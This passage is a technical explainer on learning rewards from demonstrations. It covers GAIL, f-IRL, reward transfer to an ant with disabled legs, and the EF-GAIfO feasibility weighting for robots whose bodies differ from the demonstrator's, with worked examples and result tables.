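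A discriminator that has not fully converged may still be useful. In Han and colleagues' experiment with a miniature car, planning with the GAIL baseline's learned reward worked better than using the baseline's policy, even though the reward came from a simulator and the car was real. But the reward's usefulness depends on what the discriminator happens to retain when training stops.

### Learning a fixed reward from states alone

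f-IRL learns a state-only reward r_θ(s), where θ stands for the parameters of the reward network. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward plus a bonus for random behavior, and record the states it visits.
2. Train a discriminator to separate these states from the demonstrator's. Its output gives the density ratio D/(1 − D) ≈ ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s), where ρ_θ is the learner's state measure.
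3. Use the ratio to calculate how a change in the reward would change the divergence between the two measures.
4. Adjust the reward to reduce the divergence.

The discriminator is only a measuring tool here, and one can discard it at the end. The third step uses the formula

gradient = (1/(αH)) cov( Σₜ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ).

H is the number of steps in a run, α is the weight of the randomness bonus, and cov is the covariance across the learner's runs. The function h depends on the choice of divergence. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the demonstrator's measure from the learner's, h(u) = −u. The reward then rises in states that tend to appear in the same runs as states the learner visits too rarely. (The derivation uses a formula for the probability of each run that is exact when the dynamics are deterministic.)

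In the example with S, A and B, suppose each run ends after one step and the demonstrator goes to B 90% of the time. With α = 1 and a reward of 0 everywhere, the learner goes to A and B half the time each. The ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for B and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A. The gradient is −0.4 for r(B) and +0.4 for r(A), so the update raises r(B) and lowers r(A). The updates stop when r(B) − r(A) reaches log 9, or about 2.2, because the learner then also goes to B 90% of the time. The discriminator's output is then the same for A and B, although their rewards still differ.

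To check that these rewards were reusable, Ni and colleagues took rewards learned from a single demonstration of each task and trained new policies on them from scratch. These scored 0.93 times as high as the demonstrator on Hopper, 0.88 on Walker2D, 1.02 on HalfCheetah and 0.82 on Ant. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, did about as well. It raises the reward where the demonstrator spends more time than the learner and lowers it where the learner spends more, so it doesn't need recorded actions either when the reward is state-only.

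A learned r(s) can also help with a different task when used as a potential. Ni and colleagues placed an agent in one corner of a room, with a small goal worth 1 in the opposite corner and distractions worth 0.1 in the other two. Agents trained with SAC alone always ended up at a distraction. Ni and colleagues then learned a reward for visiting all parts of the room equally often and added it to the task's reward as potential-based shaping. The shaping helped the agent reach the real goal and, by the cancellation above, could not change which policy was best.

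Ni and colleagues use Fu and colleagues' theorem to argue that f-IRL's rewards are disentangled. But the theorem assumes a reward that reproduces the demonstrator's optimal policy, and matching state frequencies does not guarantee this. If f-IRL starts with a reward of zero everywhere on the ring, the learner steps at random and, like the clockwise demonstrator, visits the four positions equally often. The ratio is then 1 everywhere and the gradient is zero, so the reward stays at zero and never favors clockwise movement.

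### Transfer to an ant with two disabled legs

In Fu and colleagues' hardest transfer test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged ant that ran forward. They learned a reward with a healthy ant, then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy on the same reward. Ni and colleagues repeated the test with f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The scores measure forward running under the true reward:

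| Method | Needs the demonstrator's actions | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | Yes | −58.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | Yes | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | No | 141.1 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | No | 145.5 |
| Training on the true reward | – | 315.5 |

(Ni and colleagues give −29.9 for GAIL's policy. This appears to be a copying error, because they took the figure from Fu and colleagues, who report −29.9 for the maze and −58.8 for the ant.)

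The new policies used a different gait. The healthy ant had run sideways, but with AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, a change that a copied policy could not have made.

The small differences among the three learned rewards mean little, because AIRL's score comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained with TRPO, while Ni and colleagues used SAC and could not reproduce AIRL's result. The table does suggest that rewards learned without actions can transfer about as well as AIRL's. But a state-only form isn't sufficient for good transfer, since an earlier adversarial method, which scored whole runs instead of single steps, got −43.4 with a state-only reward.

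All three learned rewards scored less than half as high as the true reward. With up to 50 demonstrations, f-IRL reached 232.5, which is the score of its best run, not an average. One likely reason for the gap is that a crawling ant passes through poses that a running ant never does, so the reward network has to extrapolate their value. The theorems assume that the training data covers every state.

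### When the demonstrator has different dynamics from the start

In the ant test, the learner had the demonstrator's body while it learned the reward. A robot that learns from human motion capture has to practice with its own body throughout, and it may not be able to reproduce the recorded motions.

Suppose a demonstrator moves along an 8-metre corridor at 2 metres per frame and the learner can move at most 1 metre per frame. The demonstrator's state pairs are (0,2), (2,4), (4,6) and (6,8), and the learner cannot produce any of them. GAIfO's ideal discriminator returns 0 for every learner pair, so the learner receives no reward whether it walks or stands still.

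A reward on single states would still help, because the learner can pass through positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 and earn some reward at each. However, it can lose the order of the positions, which single states do not always show. One could also slow the demonstration down in advance, as retargeting programs can, but that requires knowing the learner's limits.

Even a reward on single states can encode differences between the learner's body and the demonstrator's. In the one-step example, suppose the learner lands in A half the time when it tries for B. It can reach B in at most 50% of runs, while the demonstrator does so in 90%. If f-IRL trained with this body, it would keep raising the reward for B without limit. The learned reward would still favor B, but its size would reflect the learner's limited ability to reach B, not how much the demonstrator valued it. This could lead to the wrong choice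 in a task where B had to be weighed against something else.

### Weighting transitions by feasibility

A compromise is to keep rewards on state pairs but reduce the influence of pairs that the robot probably can't produce. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* does this with a method called EF-GAIfO. It assumes that a demonstrated transition is feasible if it resembles something the robot has already done. Each iteration has five steps:

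1. The robot practices, and its policy trains on GAIfO's usual reward.
2. A second network learns to compress the robot's own state pairs and reconstruct them.
3. The same network reconstructs the demonstrator's pairs. For each dimension of the state, the program takes the larger squared error of the two frames, then averages over the dimensions to get a total error e.
4. Each demonstrated pair gets the weight w = (τ_high − e)/(τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1. A pair with an error above the threshold τ_high has no influence, and one with an error below τ_low has full influence.
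5. The discriminator trains to maximize E_E[w log D(s,s')] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,s'))].

The same calculation as for GAIL gives the ideal discriminator:

D*(s,s') = wρ_E(s,s') / (wρ_E(s,s') + ρ_π(s,s'))

When the learner and the demonstrator produce a pair equally often, the reward −log(1 − D*) is 0.69 at full weight and 0.13 at a weight of 0.14.

With an ideal discriminator, demonstrated transitions that the robot cannot make would do little harm as long as the demonstrations also contained some it can make, since it could never collect the reward for the impossible ones. A real network generalizes, so a high score for a very fast movement also raises the scores of slightly slower ones and can lead the robot to move near its physical limits.

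The first tests used a point that had to travel 8 metres to a goal. An episode ended if the point exceeded its speed limit. In one setting, half of the 20 demonstrations were too fast. In the other, 50 demonstrations followed five paths, only two of them feasible. The method then trained a Unitree Go2 quadruped to walk to an object and pick it up, using 30 human demonstrations that deliberately included very fast and steeply tilted motion. WGAIfO, the other baseline, also weights demonstrations but was designed to detect poor ones. The table shows success rates, and those for the quadruped are ranges over four choices of target.

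| Test | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, mixed speeds | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Point, mixed paths | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Quadruped in simulation | 84–88% | 26–39% | 35–42% |
| Real quadruped | 70–80% | 10–30% | 10–20% |

The real robot had only ten trials per target choice, but the differences are large and match those in simulation. GAIfO often placed the gripper beside the object. WGAIfO tended to tilt the simulated robot too far, pressing the gripper against the ground so it could not close.

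The weights also changed as intended. In the mixed-speed test, feasible transitions had an average weight of 0.14 after 100 iterations, because the point had not yet done much. By iteration 3,000, the average had risen to 0.92, compared with 0.14 for infeasible transitions.

Because the method relies on experience, it cannot distinguish a transition the robot is unable to make from one it has not tried yet. To admit more of the demonstrations over time, the program sets its thresholds from percentiles of their reconstruction errors and gradually raises the percentile. The designer's schedule therefore partly determines how many transitions count as feasible. A low percentile would exclude some transitions even if the robot could reproduce every demonstration, and a high one would admit some even if it could reproduce none.

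The tests also gave the learner feasible examples to imitate. In the corridor, every demonstrated pair is too fast for the learner, so accurate weights would remove the whole demonstration, leaving nothing to imitate. A reward on single states would still lead the learner toward the far end.

The estimate uses only the robot's movement and leaves out terrain, obstacles and contact, so a step that is easy on a flat floor gets the same weight on a staircase. EF-GAIfO's reward also still comes from a discriminator trained against one robot's policy, so a robot with different limits would need a new training run with its own experience and weights.
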